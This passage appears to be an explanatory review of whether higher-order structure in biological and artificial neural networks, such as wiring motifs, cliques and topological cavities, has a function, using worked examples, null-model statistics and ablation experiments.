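# Whether higher-order structure in neural networks has a function, and how to test it

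## What is higher-order structure, and what would it mean for it to have a function?

A neural network is a set of units that pass signals to one another along connections. In a brain, the units are nerve cells and the connections are mostly synapses, the junctions where one cell acts on another. In an artificial network, the units are numbers that a program calculates from one another, and each connection has a weight that training adjusts. People usually describe both kinds of network one connection at a time, by which unit drives which and how strongly. Higher-order structure is any pattern that shows only when one looks at three or more units together, such as a small wiring pattern that recurs, a group in which every unit connects to every other, or a hole that several such groups enclose.

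Brains and artificial networks both contain many of these patterns, but it is harder to establish whether the patterns have a function. A pattern can be common because the network uses it, or because something simpler, such as how many connections each unit has or how close together the units are, makes it nearly unavoidable. The question is also difficult because researchers use "structure", "connection" and "function" for several different things, and evidence about one is often cited as evidence about another.

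### One network, three graphs

A network is usually described mathematically as a weighted directed graph, with a point for each unit, an arrow for each connection, and a number on each arrow for the connection's strength. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes this graph for the simplest artificial network, the fully connected feedforward network. Its units are arranged in layers, with an arrow from every unit to every unit in the next layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The survey distinguishes the architecture (the layers and arrows, which the designer fixes before training), the parameters (the weights and constants that training finds), and the activations (the units' values on a particular input). The arrows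 alone don't show what such a network has learned, because they are the same before and after training.

Neuroscientists also distinguish three kinds of connectivity, which *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) defines. Structural connectivity is the set of physical links, functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of units, and effective connectivity is the causal influence of one unit on another. Each gives a different graph on the same units, and the graphs are harder to mix up if they are called the wiring graph, the co-activity graph and the causal graph. Two units can be correlated without influencing each other, because a third drives both. A wire can also exist but go unused in the recorded activity. *The connected brain* (2016) adds that one can derive the correlations from the causal influences,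 but not the reverse. According to *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (2020), finding the causal graph requires either disturbing the system or assuming a specific model of how activity travels.

The clearest example of the three graphs disagreeing comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring is known almost completely. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the other neurons responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 animals, and only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed their strict test for a causal effect. Directly wired pairs were more likely to show an effect, but a large fraction of them counted as reliably unaffected. Conversely, a neuron called RID evoked responses in cells it isn't directly wired to, and those responses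 shrank or vanished in mutants with a defect in the release of neuropeptides (signalling molecules that diffuse between cells). The number of synapses between two neurons was also a poor predictor of how strongly their spontaneous activity correlated, which is what the co-activity graph records, and the causal measurements were a better one.

This atlas is still a graph of pairs. Each arrow represents one neuron's total effect on another over all routes, and causally connected pairs were on average 2.1 synaptic steps apart. The team stimulated one neuron at a time, so the atlas cannot show effects that two neurons produce only together. The worms were also immobilised and came from a strain less active than the wild type.

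The word "functional" adds to the confusion because researchers use it in different senses. Randi and colleagues use "functional connection" to mean a causal effect, while brain imagers use "functional connectivity" to mean a correlation. In *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link between Structure and Function* (2017), Reimann, Nolte and colleagues use "functional graph" to mean the part of the wiring whose synapses are active in a given few milliseconds. They count a synapse as active if the receiving neuron fired just after the sending one.

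The fourth object is a cloud of points in a network's activation space rather than a graph of units. Each point is one whole pattern of activity, with one coordinate per unit. *The importance of the whole* (Sizemore, Phillips-Cremins and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to get a shape from such a cloud: join all points closer together than some chosen distance and fill in the groups that result. The shape need not resemble the wiring. Suppose that two unconnected units take the values cos θ and sin θ as some input angle θ turns. Their activity patterns trace a circle, although the wiring contains no loop. Conversely, twenty units wired in a ring produce a single point if they are all silent. Anyone who reports "a loop in the network" therefore needs to say which space the loop is in.

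### Four units and a hole

The definitions are easiest to understand with an example small enough to check by hand, such as a network of four units with arrows A→B, B→D, A→C and C→D. A signal can get from A to D through B or through C, and there is a gap between these two routes.

To make "gap" precise, mathematicians turn the graph into a solid object called the flag complex, or clique complex. They fill in a triangle wherever three units all connect to one another, a tetrahedron wherever four do, and so on. A filled group of k+1 units is a simplex of dimension k, so a single unit is a 0-simplex, a connection is a 1-simplex and a filled triangle is a 2-simplex. A cavity is a hole that simplices surround but do not fill. Betti numbers count the independent cavities by dimension: β0 is the number of connected pieces, β1 the number of unfilled loops, and β2 the number of hollow voids, like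 the space inside a football.

In the example no three units are all connected, so there is nothing to fill. Joining four units into one piece takes three arrows, and every arrow after that closes one loop. With four arrows,

β1 = connections − units + 1 = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

Adding the arrow A→D removes the hole. The units A, B and D are now all connected to one another, and so are A, C and D, which gives two filled triangles that share the edge from A to D. We can check the result with the Euler characteristic, which is the number of units minus the number of connections plus the number of triangles (and so on, with alternating signs). Here it is 4 − 5 + 2 = 1, and it always equals β0 − β1 + β2 − …. There is one connected piece, so β0 is 1, and two flat triangles with a common edge cannot enclose a void, so β2 is 0. This gives 1 − β1 + 0 = 1, so β1 is 0. The general rule gives the same answer,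 since β1 is the number of independent loops (now two) minus the number that filled triangles account for (also two).

The direction of the arrows, which we have ignored so far, matters a good deal. The triangle A→B, B→D, A→D is a feedforward loop, in which one unit drives another both directly and through a third. A pattern like this is called a motif if it recurs in a network more often than a stated null model predicts. A null model is a family of randomised networks that keep some chosen properties of the real one. The same triangle is a directed simplex of dimension 2, because its units have an order, from a source that only sends to a sink that only receives. Reimann and colleagues build a directed flag complex, which fills in only groups with such an order.

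If the new arrow runs D→A instead, the triangle A→B→D→A is a cycle, with no source or sink, and so is the triangle through C. The directed construction fills neither, so β1 = 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Adding the arrow therefore changes the count from one to either zero or two, depending on its direction, while an analysis that ignores direction gives zero in both cases. Directed simplices make up a smaller share of the possible arrangements in larger groups. If four units are all connected to one another, with no two-way connections, their six arrows can be arranged in 64 ways, and only 24 are directed simplices.

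A fully connected feedforward network has no connections within a layer and none that skip a layer, so it cannot contain a triangle. Ballester and colleagues draw one with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 units. It has 10 units and 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 connections, which gives 22 − 10 + 1 = 13 unfilled loops before any training. Counting loops in that graph therefore measures only the network's architecture.

Persistent homology takes the weights into account by starting with the unconnected units and lowering a threshold on connection strength, so that connections are added from strongest to weakest. It records the threshold at which each cavity appears (its birth) and the threshold at which it is filled (its death). For example, the connections in the four-unit network could have strengths 0.9 for A→B, 0.8 for B→D, 0.7 for A→C, 0.6 for C→D and 0.3 for A→D. The first three connections join the four separate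 units into one piece. At 0.6, C→D closes the loop and creates a cavity. At 0.3, A→D fills both triangles and so fills the cavity. The cavity's lifetime is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

If A→D has strength 0.65 instead, it enters before C→D does, each triangle fills the moment it closes, and no cavity ever appears. The two networks have exactly the same arrows, but persistent homology picks up the order of their strengths, which Sizemore and colleagues note is useful when the measured values are unreliable. They also treat long-lived cavities as more fundamental and short-lived ones as more likely to be noise. This is a reasonable way to separate signal from measurement error, but it is an assumption, and a cavity can persist for a long time without anything in the network depending on it.

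A cavity also has no definite list of members. If we add a fifth unit E to the original four, with arrows A→E and E→B, the triangle A, E, B fills in, and the loop around the hole can run either directly along A→B or through E. Both loops enclose the same cavity, and neither is more correct. Software typically reports only one of the many possible loops. This doesn't affect the count of cavities, but it is a problem for an experimenter who wants to interfere with "the units of the cavity".

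### Groups in the wiring, groups in the rule, groups in the data

All the structures described above are built from pairwise relations. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex*, an introduction to these methods for neuroscientists, explains that a clique complex encodes the same information as the graph that defines it. Filling in a triangle is a convention, so it does not show that the three units act together as a group.

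*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) distinguishes three things that the term "higher-order" tends to conflate: the mechanism that governs a system, the behaviour that the mechanism produces, and the representation used to describe either one. A mechanism is higher-order if the rule for some unit cannot be written as a sum of terms that each involve at most one other unit. An ordinary artificial neuron meets this definition. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and it computes x + y − 1 and replaces negative totals with zero. It outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. No sum f(x) + g(y) can match that, because if the sum is 0 for the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), it must also be 0 for (1,1). The inputs therefore influence the unit jointly, even though each connection joins only two units.

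Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, prove in general that the number of variables that must act jointly is a property of the update rule, and that no change of notation can lower it. One of their examples has four units that are all connected. In one version, unit 1 switches on only if all three of the others are on; in another, it switches on if at least two are. The graph is the same in both versions, but they behave differently when exactly two neighbours are on. An all-to-all group in a wiring diagram is therefore compatible with either rule, and with many rules that involve no joint action.

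Higher-order behaviour is described statistically, in terms of synergy and redundancy. An example of synergy is when x and y are independent fair coin flips and z is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither x nor y alone gives any information about z, but together they determine it, so the pair carries one bit about z. An example of redundancy is when x, y and z are all copies of the same fair coin flip. Each of x and y carries the full bit about z, so the pair carries no more than either one.

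A flag complex built from pairwise co-activity does not show the dependence in the XOR case. Any two of the three variables are independent, so their co-activity graph has no connections and its flag complex is three isolated points. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, warn that a complex built from a correlation matrix can miss information present only in the joint distribution. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) reports something similar in models with real group interactions, where the synergy appeared only at the group level and low-order measurements could not detect it.

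Rosas and colleagues also argue the converse, that purely pairwise mechanisms can produce higher-order behaviour. Their example is a system of three two-valued units in which each unit tends to differ from the other two, although all three cannot differ from one another at once. In the extreme case, the system is equally likely to be in any of the six states in which the units do not all agree. The total dependence among the three units is then 3 − log₂6, or about 0.415 bits, which is more than the sum of the three pairwise dependences, about 0.245 bits (0.082 each).

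Whether that counts as "higher-order" depends on the test, and the two sources don't quite agree on which to use. Pérez-Reche asks whether the logarithm of the joint distribution can be written as a sum of terms that each involve at most two variables. It always can for a system in thermal equilibrium under pairwise forces, so this system is pairwise by his test. The arithmetic is not in dispute, but adding up pairwise dependences is a cruder test than fitting the best pairwise model. Pérez-Reche still reaches the same practical conclusion as Rosas and colleagues, that observation alone does not identify the mechanism. He gets there by other routes, such as a hidden common influence that leaves irreducible dependence among units with no direct interaction. Identifying the mechanism requires further assumptions, finely resolved dynamics, or interventions.

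### Intervening, and what "function" means

Two interventions recur throughout work on artificial networks, and a tiny network shows both. Let P be a unit that computes x + y, let Q be the both-inputs-on unit from above, and let the output be P − 2Q. On the four possible inputs this gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. (Change the −2 to −1 and the same wiring computes "at least one input is on". Both versions have five units, six connections and two loops that nothing fills, so the number of loops in the wiring cannot distinguish them.)

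Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its value to zero. Setting Q to zero leaves the output correct on three inputs, but on (1,1) the output becomes 2 instead of 0. Other replacement values are possible, and the choice can change the conclusion. In a brain, the counterpart is a lesion or temporarily silencing a cell.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another and leaves the rest of the run alone. This tests what difference the particular value makes, while ablation tests what happens without the component's contribution. If we run the network on (1,0), where the output should be 1, but give Q the value it had on (1,1), the output drops to −1. Ablating Q on (1,0) would have changed nothing, since Q was already zero there.

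"Q has a function" can mean three things. It can mean that Q makes a causal contribution to the behaviour, which the ablation shows. It can mean that Q represents the fact that both inputs are on, and that a later stage uses Q's value as that information. Or it can mean that Q is there because training (or, in an animal, evolution) favoured it for reducing errors.

Carrying information, having a causal effect and having evolved to produce that effect are different properties, and they don't always occur together. If the arrow from Q to the output is cut, an observer can still tell from Q whether both inputs are on, but the network no longer uses that information. A unit that holds the value 5 on every input represents nothing about the input, but it can still be causally indispensable if later units depend on that constant. The heart's thump is a reliable effect of the heart and useful to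 doctors, but nobody thinks hearts evolved to make it. Similarly, a wiring pattern might have effects even if it is a by-product of nearby cells connecting more readily than distant ones.

A cavity poses a further problem because it has no value to overwrite. Removing the hole in the four-unit example while keeping the same four units requires either cutting an arrow, which breaks a route from A to D, or adding an arrow across the hole, such as A→D or B→C, which opens a new route. If the behaviour then changes, the change in routes may be the cause and the hole may be irrelevant. Bailey (2026), whose review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* is mostly enthusiastic about these methods, concedes that a loop or cavity "is not yet an explanation".

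### A ladder of claims

Claims about a higher-order structure differ enormously in strength, and it helps to put them in order.

1. The structure is present. Somebody has counted it, in a wiring, co-activity or causal graph, or in activation space, and has made clear which.
2. It exceeds chance, meaning that the real network has more of it than a null model does. The result is only as good as the list of properties that the null model preserves, and suitable controls can be hard to make: according to *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes*, nobody yet knows how to construct sparse random directed graphs with a chosen surplus of simplices.
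3. It predicts behaviour. Reimann and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they report, for a simulated piece of rat cortex, that neurons which share larger directed simplices fire more in step.
4. Altering it changes behaviour. This takes an intervention, on a real network or a simulated one.
5. The change is specific to the structure and not to its parts. A comparable alteration to the same units and connections, one that leaves the structure intact, does not have the same effect.
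6. Its mechanism is known. Someone can trace step by step how the structure produces the behaviour, and can predict the result of an intervention that nobody has tried.

A structure can miss the second rung and still reach the sixth. Q occurs only once in its network, which would not be unusual under any null model, but the network can't compute XOR without it. A pattern can also be a thousand times more common than chance predicts and have no effect. Getting from the third rung to the fifth therefore requires experiments rather than better counting.

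## Does a common wiring motif have a characteristic function?

The best-known higher-order patterns are motifs. In the early 2000s, biologists found some of the same motifs in gene networks and in the nervous system of a worm, and proposed that they are building blocks, each with a particular job. The proposal claims both that evolution favoured each motif because it is useful and that the motif does much the same thing wherever it occurs. High counts are weak evidence for the first claim. Whether the second is true depends on details that a wiring diagram leaves out, mainly the sign and strength of each connection and the way each unit combines its inputs.

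### Counting against chance

In *Network Motifs* (2002), Milo and five co-authors set out the method that most later work uses. They counted every connected pattern of three or four units in a network (there are 13 possible patterns with three units and 199 with four) and then counted the same patterns in randomised versions of the network. Each pattern gets a z-score:

z = (real count − mean randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts.

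The usual way to randomise a network is to pick two arrows, say U→V and X→Y, swap their targets to give U→Y and X→V, and repeat this thousands of times. Every unit keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows, so a pattern can't score highly only because a few units are highly connected. For four-unit patterns, Milo's team also kept the counts of three-unit patterns fixed, so that a larger pattern would not score highly only because it contained a common smaller one. They called a pattern a motif if the chance of a randomised network containing at least as many copies as the real one was below 1%.

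The table gives some of their results. A bi-fan is two units that both drive the same two other units. A bi-parallel is the four-unit network from the previous section, in which A reaches D through both B and C.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feedforward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
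| *C. elegans* neurons | Feedforward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |
| A logic chip | Feedforward loop | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

A high z-score means that a surplus is unlikely to be due to chance, but the surplus can still be small. The randomised worm networks contain 90 feedforward loops on average and the real one contains 125, so the number of connections per neuron can account for about 70% of the real loops. The count doesn't show which 35 or so are extra.

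The score also tends to grow with the size of the network. When Milo's team cut the *E. coli* network into pieces of different sizes, feedforward loops made up about the same share of three-unit patterns in every piece, but their share in the randomised pieces fell sharply as the pieces got larger. The chip has 10,383 components and the worm network 252, so part of the gap between their scores of 285 and 3.7 probably reflects size. *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2004) dealt with this by comparing the whole profile of scores across patterns, and grouped networks with similar profiles into "superfamilies".

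### Motifs that nobody selected

The feedforward loop and the bi-fan are motifs in both gene networks and the worm's nervous system, and Milo's team suggested that this is because both systems evolved to process information. Artzy-Randrup and three co-authors objected in *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (2004) that cells have positions in real nervous systems but not in the randomised networks. Neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones, and randomising a network by exchanging the targets of its arrows destroys that tendency.

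To show the consequence, they placed 900 units on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. No rule favoured any pattern. Compared with 2,000 randomised versions of itself, the network still had z-scores above 2 for the feedforward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, all of which Milo's team had reported in the worm.

A simpler case shows where the surplus comes from. Suppose that 100 units form ten separate clusters of ten, and that each unit sends an arrow to each other unit in its cluster with probability 0.3. Three units can form a feedforward loop in six ways, depending on which unit is the source, which is the middle and which is the sink, and each way has probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Each cluster has 120 trios, which makes 1,200 in total, so the expected number of loops is 1,200 × 6 × 0.027, or about 194. If the same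 number of arrows were scattered at random over all 100 units, the probability of any one arrow would fall to 0.3 × 9/99, or about 0.0273, and the 161,700 trios would give 161,700 × 6 × 0.0273³, or about 20 loops. Clustering alone makes the count about ten times higher, because if A connects to B and B to C, all three are in the same cluster, and an arrow from A to C is much more likely than one between two units picked at random.

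The way a network grows can have a similar effect. Artzy-Randrup and her co-authors also grew networks one unit at a time, attaching each new unit preferentially to units that already had many connections. Feedforward loops were significantly over-represented when every arrow ran from the older unit to the newer one, and significantly under-represented when each arrow's direction was random. Neither growth rule selects for or against the loop, but someone who saw only the finished networks would conclude that evolution had favoured it in one and opposed it in the other.

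The grid shows that proximity can produce these motifs, but not that it accounts for all of the worm's surplus, because its makers did not try to match the worm's counts. Finding out how much proximity explains takes a null model that includes it. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, describe a family of models that can. An exponential random graph model assigns each possible network a probability proportional to

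exp(θ₁ × count₁ + θ₂ × count₂ + …),

where each count is the number of times some feature occurs. The features can be arrows, units with many inputs, feedforward loops, or connections between units that lie close together. Fitting the model to a real network gives a value of θ for each feature. If the θ for feedforward loops is reliably above zero, the network has more of them than all the other features in the model would lead one to expect. The method also tests all the patterns together. That is an advantage over separate z-scores, because (as Stivala and Lomi report from earlier work) the counts of different motifs are not always independent and don't always follow a bell curve.

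In gene networks, the feedforward loop remained over-represented under this method in both *E. coli* and yeast. The scarcity of three-unit cycles followed from other features of the wiring, so it need not reflect selection against feedback. The question is less settled for the worm, because the model of this family that Stivala and Lomi mention for its 279 neurons treats each pair of neurons as independent and so cannot include triangles. They also say that a better null model only corrects the statistics, and that functional and evolutionary significance is "another matter entirely". The same problem applies to the cliques and cavities that researchers count in brain wiring.

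The choice of null model and data may also explain a disagreement about food webs. Milo's team found the feedforward loop under-represented in them. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, found it significantly over-represented in the web of Little Rock Lake, one of the seven webs Milo's team had analysed.

### Layered networks and what training adds

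Artificial networks raise a stricter version of the same objection, because their designers decide in advance which arrows can exist. In a feedforward network, signals only travel forward, so cycles are impossible. If units also have connections that skip layers, feedforward loops follow automatically. Put n units in order and let each earlier unit send an arrow to each later one with probability p. Any three units then form a feedforward loop if all three arrows between them are present, so the expected number is

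C(n,3) × p³,

where C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three units from n. With 20 units and p = 0.5, that is 1,140 × 0.125, or about 143 loops, and no cycles.

One possible null model for this network keeps the connected pairs but sets the direction of each arrow by a coin flip. A triangle has eight possible sets of directions, six of them feedforward loops and two of them cycles, so the null model predicts about 107 loops and 36 cycles. By comparison, the real network appears to have a surplus of feedforward loops and a striking absence of feedback, but both results come only from the rule that signals travel forward. A null model that kept each unit's number of incoming and outgoing arrows would recover part of the order, since the first unit would still only send and the last would only receive, but it could still contain cycles among the other units.

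In a layered network, the architecture alone can determine the number of feedforward loops. A fully connected network with layers of 4, 3 and 2 units and no skip connections has no triangles, as the previous section explained. Connecting every unit in the first layer to every unit in the third creates 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 feedforward loops before training begins. Researchers draw attribution graphs to show how learned features in a language model influence one another on a single prompt. The edges in these graphs also run only forward, so a count of feedforward loops means little without a comparison to forward-only random graphs.

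In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) looked for motifs that training creates. They trained a fully connected network, with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units, to sort artificial data into four classes. The features formed a tree-like hierarchy in one dataset and four independent groups in the other. The researchers also tried three standard ways of choosing the random starting weights. The tasks were easy, and the network reached perfect accuracy within a few passes through the data.

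Every permitted arrow exists both before and after training, so Zambra and colleagues had to decide which weights counted as connections. They fitted a bell curve to all the weights and discarded those where the curve was at least 55% of its peak height. If the weights really follow a bell curve, this removes everything within about 1.1 standard deviations of the mean, or roughly 73% of the connections. They acknowledge that they set this threshold by rule of thumb, partly to keep the computation manageable. They then used standard motif-finding software to score patterns of four and six units.

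Two four-unit patterns, the diamond and the bi-parallel, had the highest scores for both datasets and all three kinds of starting weights. They were also the most significant patterns before training, most clearly with the two kinds of starting weights that led to the fastest learning. The team suggests that useful motifs in the starting network might speed up learning. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the three kinds of starting weights also differ in size, which can itself affect the speed of learning. The six-unit results varied more between conditions and had no clear relation to the four-unit ones.

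The architecture could produce much of this result. When connections only join neighbouring layers, four units can form a closed ring in just two ways. Either two units in one layer both drive the same two units in the next, or one unit drives two others that both drive a fourth. With all its connections in place, the 31-20-10-4 network contains 97,170 rings of the first kind and 62,500 of the second, whatever its weights are. A shuffle that ignores layers can take two connections, one from layer 1 to layer 2 and one from layer 2 to layer 3, and replace them with one from layer 1 to layer 3 and one within layer 2. The randomised networks then contain connections that the architecture rules out, and the permitted patterns look unusually common by comparison.

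Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias is possible, and propose testing for it by training a network in which the common motifs are initially rare and checking whether they return. They did not remove any motif to see whether accuracy fell, so their evidence reaches the second rung of the ladder at most.

### A loop that measures time

The strongest evidence that a motif does something useful comes from feedforward loops in bacterial genes. Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, describe the mechanism. Gene X makes a protein that switches on genes Y and Z, and Y's protein also acts on Z. Suppose that Z switches on only when X is active and enough of Y's protein has accumulated. When X becomes active, Y's protein builds up towards a maximum, Y_max, at a pace set by the rate α at which the cell removes it. Z has to wait until the amount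 of Y passes a threshold T, which takes a time

τ = −(1/α) × ln(1 − T/Y_max).

If α is 1 and the threshold is half the maximum, the delay is ln 2, or about 0.69 time units. A pulse of X that lasts 0.5 units brings Y to only 39% of its maximum, so Z never switches on. A pulse that lasts 2 units switches Z on after 0.69 units. When X stops, Z's production stops at once, even if Y's protein remains, because Z needs both X and Y. Biologists call the loop a persistence detector because it doesn't respond to brief signals but responds quickly when a long one ends.

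According to Kashtan and colleagues, experiments in *E. coli* by Mangan, Alon and others confirmed this behaviour. In the lecture *Network motifs*, Alon (2012) presents the bacterium's loop for using the sugar arabinose as an example, alongside the fluorescent-protein method for measuring gene activity. Kashtan and colleagues also describe a version with several output genes, which switch on one after another if each has its own threshold for Y. Measurements of the genes that build *E. coli*'s flagella (the rotating tails it swims with) showed that they switch on in the order in which the cell assembles the parts.

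These results establish what particular loops do, given the signs of their connections and the rule by which Z combines its inputs. The wiring pattern determines neither. If Z switches on when X *or* Y is present, it responds immediately when X appears but stays on after X stops until Y decays below the threshold, so the same wiring now delays the end of the response instead of its start. If Y represses Z instead of activating it, Z switches on at once and shuts off when Y has built up, producing a pulse.

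The evidence for what the loops do in the worm's nervous system is still far from complete. Kashtan and colleagues discuss one loop in which sensory neurons that detect touch and noxious chemicals connect to two neurons, AVD and AVA. AVD also connects to AVA, which drives backward movement. In their model, this circuit could make the worm back away only from a stimulus that lasts long enough, and AVD could act as a short memory that combines brief signals from different senses. But they had to choose the rules by which the neurons combine inputs. They also cite an experiment in which destroying AVD removed AVA's sensory input. That shows AVD matters, but the same loss would occur if signals simply passed from the sensory neurons through AVD to AVA, so the experiment doesn't test whether the loop measures how long a stimulus lasts.

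In logic chips, the feedforward loop has a different function. Engineers often build an exclusive-or (XOR) from four NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The first gate combines the two original inputs, the next two each combine one original input with the first gate's output, and the last gate combines those two results. Each original input therefore reaches a second-stage gate both directly and through the first gate, which forms a feedforward loop. In the five chips that Kashtan and colleagues examined, 70% to 100% of the feedforward loops belonged to the five-unit structure at the core of this module. The loops are there because engineers chose a standard way to compute XOR, not because they wanted to filter out brief signals.

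The loop is also common in networks where no one has proposed that it processes signals in this way. Gorochowski and colleagues found it significantly over-represented in every real network they tested, including air traffic, emails and votes for Wikipedia administrators. The networks differed in how their loops overlapped. In the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast, two of the twelve possible ways for a pair of loops to overlap accounted for 80–90% of cases, whereas in the worm the most common arrangements had one neuron receiving input from most of the others. Gorochowski and colleagues take these differences as a sign of function, although the null-model problem applies to overlaps between loops as much as to the loops themselves. They also cite a computer experiment by Burda and colleagues, who evolved artificial gene networks to perform set tasks. Simple tasks produced motifs that each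 had a separate function, but the motifs produced by harder tasks could be understood only as parts of the whole network.

### The bi-fan and the limits of a wiring diagram

The bi-fan is an even clearer case of one pattern with many behaviours. Its two inputs, X and Y, each act on both outputs, Z and W. In yeast, some bi-fans consist entirely of activating connections, while others mix activation and repression. In a model of about thirty differential equations, which follows each gene from regulator binding to protein production, different versions of the bi-fan behave differently even when the reaction rates are the same. When both inputs activate the outputs, an output behaves as an AND gate if it needs both inputs and as an OR gate if either is enough. A version with mixed signs passes each input to its own output. The timing and height of the model's responses to short pulses also vary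 widely with the reaction rates, and the versions have no response in common.

A bi-fan in a particular cell may still have a function, but one can't infer it from the arrows alone. Classifying the loops as all-activating or mixed isn't enough either, since the AND and OR versions have the same signs. An experimenter would have to measure how the inputs combine at each target and how fast everything happens. In many networks nobody has those data, and often nobody has shown that all the connections of a motif are active at the same time.

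Work from 2026 tries to connect the details of the feedforward loop to how common its variants are. Each of the loop's three arrows can activate or repress, which gives eight types. In four of them, called coherent, the direct and indirect routes push the output in the same direction. In the other four, called incoherent, the routes oppose each other. In *E. coli* and yeast, by far the most common coherent type is C1, in which all three arrows activate, and by far the most common incoherent type is I1, in which X activates Y and Z, and Y represses Z.

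Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik (2026), in *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks*, ask whether the common types transmit information in a distinctive way. They calculate how many bits the output Z carries about the input X, and compare this with the number for a matched circuit in which two independent inputs drive the two routes. The difference, which they call interference information, is the part due to the routes sharing an input. It is positive when the routes reinforce each other and negative when they oppose each other. For one plausible set of reaction rates, ranking the types by the size of their interference information gives nearly the same order as ranking them by abundance in *E. coli*, but ranking them by total information does not.

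The match is suggestive but weaker than it looks. Four types have only 24 possible orders, so a rough match within a class would not be very unlikely by chance. The first set of rates did not reproduce the yeast order, and the team then searched by computer for rates that would give both organisms the pattern set by their observed abundances. To guard against forcing the result, they made all four types in a class share the same rates and ran the same search on the total information, which failed to fit consistently. Even so, the search shows only that some rates would make interference match abundance, not that cells have those rates.

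Nandi and colleagues do not rule out explanations from evolutionary history, mutation or network growth, and they note that the overall balance of activation and repression may affect the counts. For example, suppose that each regulator either activates all its targets or represses all of them, and that 70% are activators. C1 needs both X and Y to be activators, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. I1 needs X to be an activator and Y a repressor, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The only other possible types are a coherent one, with probability 0.21, and an incoherent one, with probability 0.09. C1 and I1 would then be the most common types in their classes without any selection for what they do. Real regulators are less uniform, so this is a null model to test, not an explanation. Nandi and colleagues propose building the different types as synthetic circuits with matched protein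 levels and timescales and measuring the interference in each, which would be a more direct test.

The behaviour of motifs with feedback can also depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs*, models two standard motifs. In winner-take-all competition, two groups of neurons excite themselves and suppress each other through a shared inhibitory unit. In divisive normalisation, a pooled signal scales down the activity of a whole population. The competition model has three units, each either on or off, so the circuit has eight states. Under any constant input, it settles into a fixed state. But alternating between two inputs can make it switch between two states, with the same group winning in both and the inhibitory unit on in only one. Testing each input separately would not reveal this switching.

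Connecting the two motifs adds behaviour that neither has alone. Dehghani looked for sets of states that some sequence of inputs rearranges reversibly. With the motifs side by side but unconnected, there were 34 such sets, and none involved both motifs changing at once. Both changed at once in 35 of 57 sets when the winner of the competition controlled the normalisation, and in 15 of 46 when the normalisation controlled the competition. These models are small and simplified, and Dehghani offers no recordings from real circuits. The models do show that a complete list of what a motif does in isolation can omit what it does when connected to something else.

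### One loop, two functions, two ablation results

The same ambiguity appears if we rebuild the previous section's XOR network as a feedforward loop, in which unit A drives unit C both directly and through unit B. A adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. B computes A − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. C computes A + wB, where w is the weight of the connection from B, and the network outputs "on" if C is above 0.5. The table gives the values for two choices of w, and for the network with B ablated (set to zero).

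| Inputs | A | B | C if w = −1 | C if w = −2 | C if B is ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 (off) |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | 2 (on) |

As in the earlier version, a weight w of −2 on the connection from B gives XOR, and a weight of −1 gives OR. The function changes at w = −1.5, so the connection is negative in both networks and differs only in strength. A motif count would therefore score the two networks the same. Ablating B does not change the OR network's answers, but it makes the XOR network wrong when both inputs are 1, so an experimenter would correctly find B unnecessary for OR and essential for XOR.

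B affects C even in the OR network. When both inputs are on, B holds C at 1 instead of 2, but the final threshold removes the difference. If a later unit used C's numerical value, removing B would matter. The result of the ablation therefore depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures as well as on the weights. The same is true of the feedforward loop that researchers have reported in a language model.

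Ablating B also tests B rather than the loop. Cutting the direct arrow from A to C breaks the loop too, but C can then never rise above zero, so both networks output "off" for every input. They fail because they have lost their main route, and a network with no loop would fail the same way if it lost its own. Changing w from −2 to −1 is more informative because it keeps all three units and arrows, yet the network no longer computes XOR. The loop is therefore not sufficient for XOR. It isn't necessary either, since the previous section's version computes XOR without any triangle.

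## Do cliques and cavities in brain wiring shape activity?

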